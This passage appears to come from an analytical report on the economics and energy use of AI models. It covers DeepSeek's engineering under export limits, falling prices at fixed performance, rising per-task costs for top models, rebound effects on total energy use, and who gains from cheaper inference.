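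It is harder to determine how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from American export limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that combined fast calculation with fast data exchange between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips less than half as fast. A year later the United States barred that too. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, and arranged the work so that calculation continued while data moved. Engineers using H100s would not have needed to go that far.

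V3's larger savings came from methods that help on any chip, such as sending each token through only a few experts, doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and compressing what the model stores about earlier text. Google researchers had published the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, before there were any export limits. Other Chinese companies faced the same limits and didn't produce a model like V3 in 2024. Scarce chips probably made efficiency more urgent for DeepSeek and explain some of the engineering well, but they can't be the whole explanation.

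Later Chinese developers have mostly published costs for single stages of training. MiniMax gave about $535,000 for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model in 2025, excluding pretraining. Moonshot said that a circulating figure of $4.6 million for its Kimi K2 Thinking wasn't official, and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research. For many newer models, the figures that circulate are size and price. Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek's V4 Flash of July 2026 at 304 billion parameters, $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, and thought it might be the best value available. Price is a poor guide to training cost, since a company can sell below cost to win customers or well above it.

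### Prices at a fixed level of performance

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Stanford HAI calculated that using a model that matched GPT-3.5's score on MMLU cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a 280-fold fall. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

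More recent figures show a similar trend but need careful interpretation. On the first ARC test, OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in December 2024 at roughly $4,500 per task, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better a year later for about $12. Much of that 390-fold fall came from running fewer attempts in parallel, because the o3 test had deliberately used a very large number. Muse Ember's threefold saving over Haiku 5.5 is a cleaner comparison because both models took the same tests and got the same score.

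The cost per task of the best model, by contrast, has risen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the main token prices by another 20% in November. The cost per task still doubled, from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 in late October to $26.54.

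Companies now sell both to buyers who want the most capable model and to buyers who want a cheap one. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta, which had presented its Llama models as an open alternative to OpenAI, repositioned itself in 2026 as a low-cost competitor with closed models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) opens by claiming "more intelligence per dollar" than Anthropic's and OpenAI's small models. Efficiency has become a selling point, which Schwartz and colleagues could not say in 2019. But Meta had introduced the expensive Muse Wonder only four weeks earlier, and the cheap model adds to its range without replacing anything.

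### Whether cheaper use lowers total use

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that better efficiency can't be assumed to reduce AI's environmental burden. Besides the extra use behind the Jevons paradox (direct rebound), lower prices can have indirect effects, as when companies build models into products that previously had none. A simple model shows what the argument depends on. If the energy and price of one use both fall by a factor of k, and use grows by a factor of k to the power ε, then total energy changes by

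$$k^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{1}{k} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If the price and energy of one use both fall tenfold, the effect on total energy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. With ε at 0.5, use about triples and total energy falls by about two thirds. With ε at 1.3, use rises about 20-fold and total energy doubles. Total energy rises only if ε is above 1, and nobody has measured ε well for language models.

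Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that the computing done in the world's data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018. Their electricity use rose only 6%, because efficiency improved almost as fast as demand grew.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, after five years of 12% annual growth. It projects about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made capital investments of roughly $250 billion in 2024 and over $400 billion in 2025, and data centres and chips accounted for most of the increase. This spending suggests that the companies don't expect efficiency to reduce their need for hardware.

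Google's published figures allow a rough comparison of efficiency gains with growth in use. Google reported that the energy for a median text prompt to Gemini fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Over about the same period, the tokens it processed each month across all its products rose from 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion, nearly 50-fold. If energy per token had fallen as fast as energy per prompt, total energy use would still have risen by about half. The two figures cover different services, so the calculation shows only that use grew enough to cancel the gain in efficiency.

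None of this proves that low prices caused the growth. Models also became much more capable, and people would have used them more even at constant prices. Part of Google's increase came from AI summaries that it added to search results without users asking or paying for them. Cheap inference let Google afford this, which is an indirect rebound of the kind Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford describe, but competition with ChatGPT may have mattered just as much. There is good evidence that efficiency gains haven't reduced total energy use, but only weak evidence of how much of the growth they caused.

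### Who gains from lower prices

Lower prices most clearly benefit buyers. A small company can now pay 14 cents for what cost three times as much a few weeks earlier, and a researcher without GPUs can label thousands of documents for a few dollars.

Lower prices only partly improve access for research, because a paid interface hides the model's parameters however cheap it is. Open-weight models help more, but the gap between them and the leading models has widened. In October, the best open-weight model available to download scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, 26 points behind the leader. ARC Prize entries show how much a small team can do with a downloaded model, provided that some company keeps releasing such models.

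Prices give only a weak incentive to save energy. They reward developers for using less GPU time per task, which on the same chip usually means less electricity. But electricity is such a small part of the rental price that data-centre operators who halved their power use could cut their prices by no more than a few percent. Customers comparing cost per task also can't tell whether the electricity came from a French nuclear plant or a coal-heavy grid.
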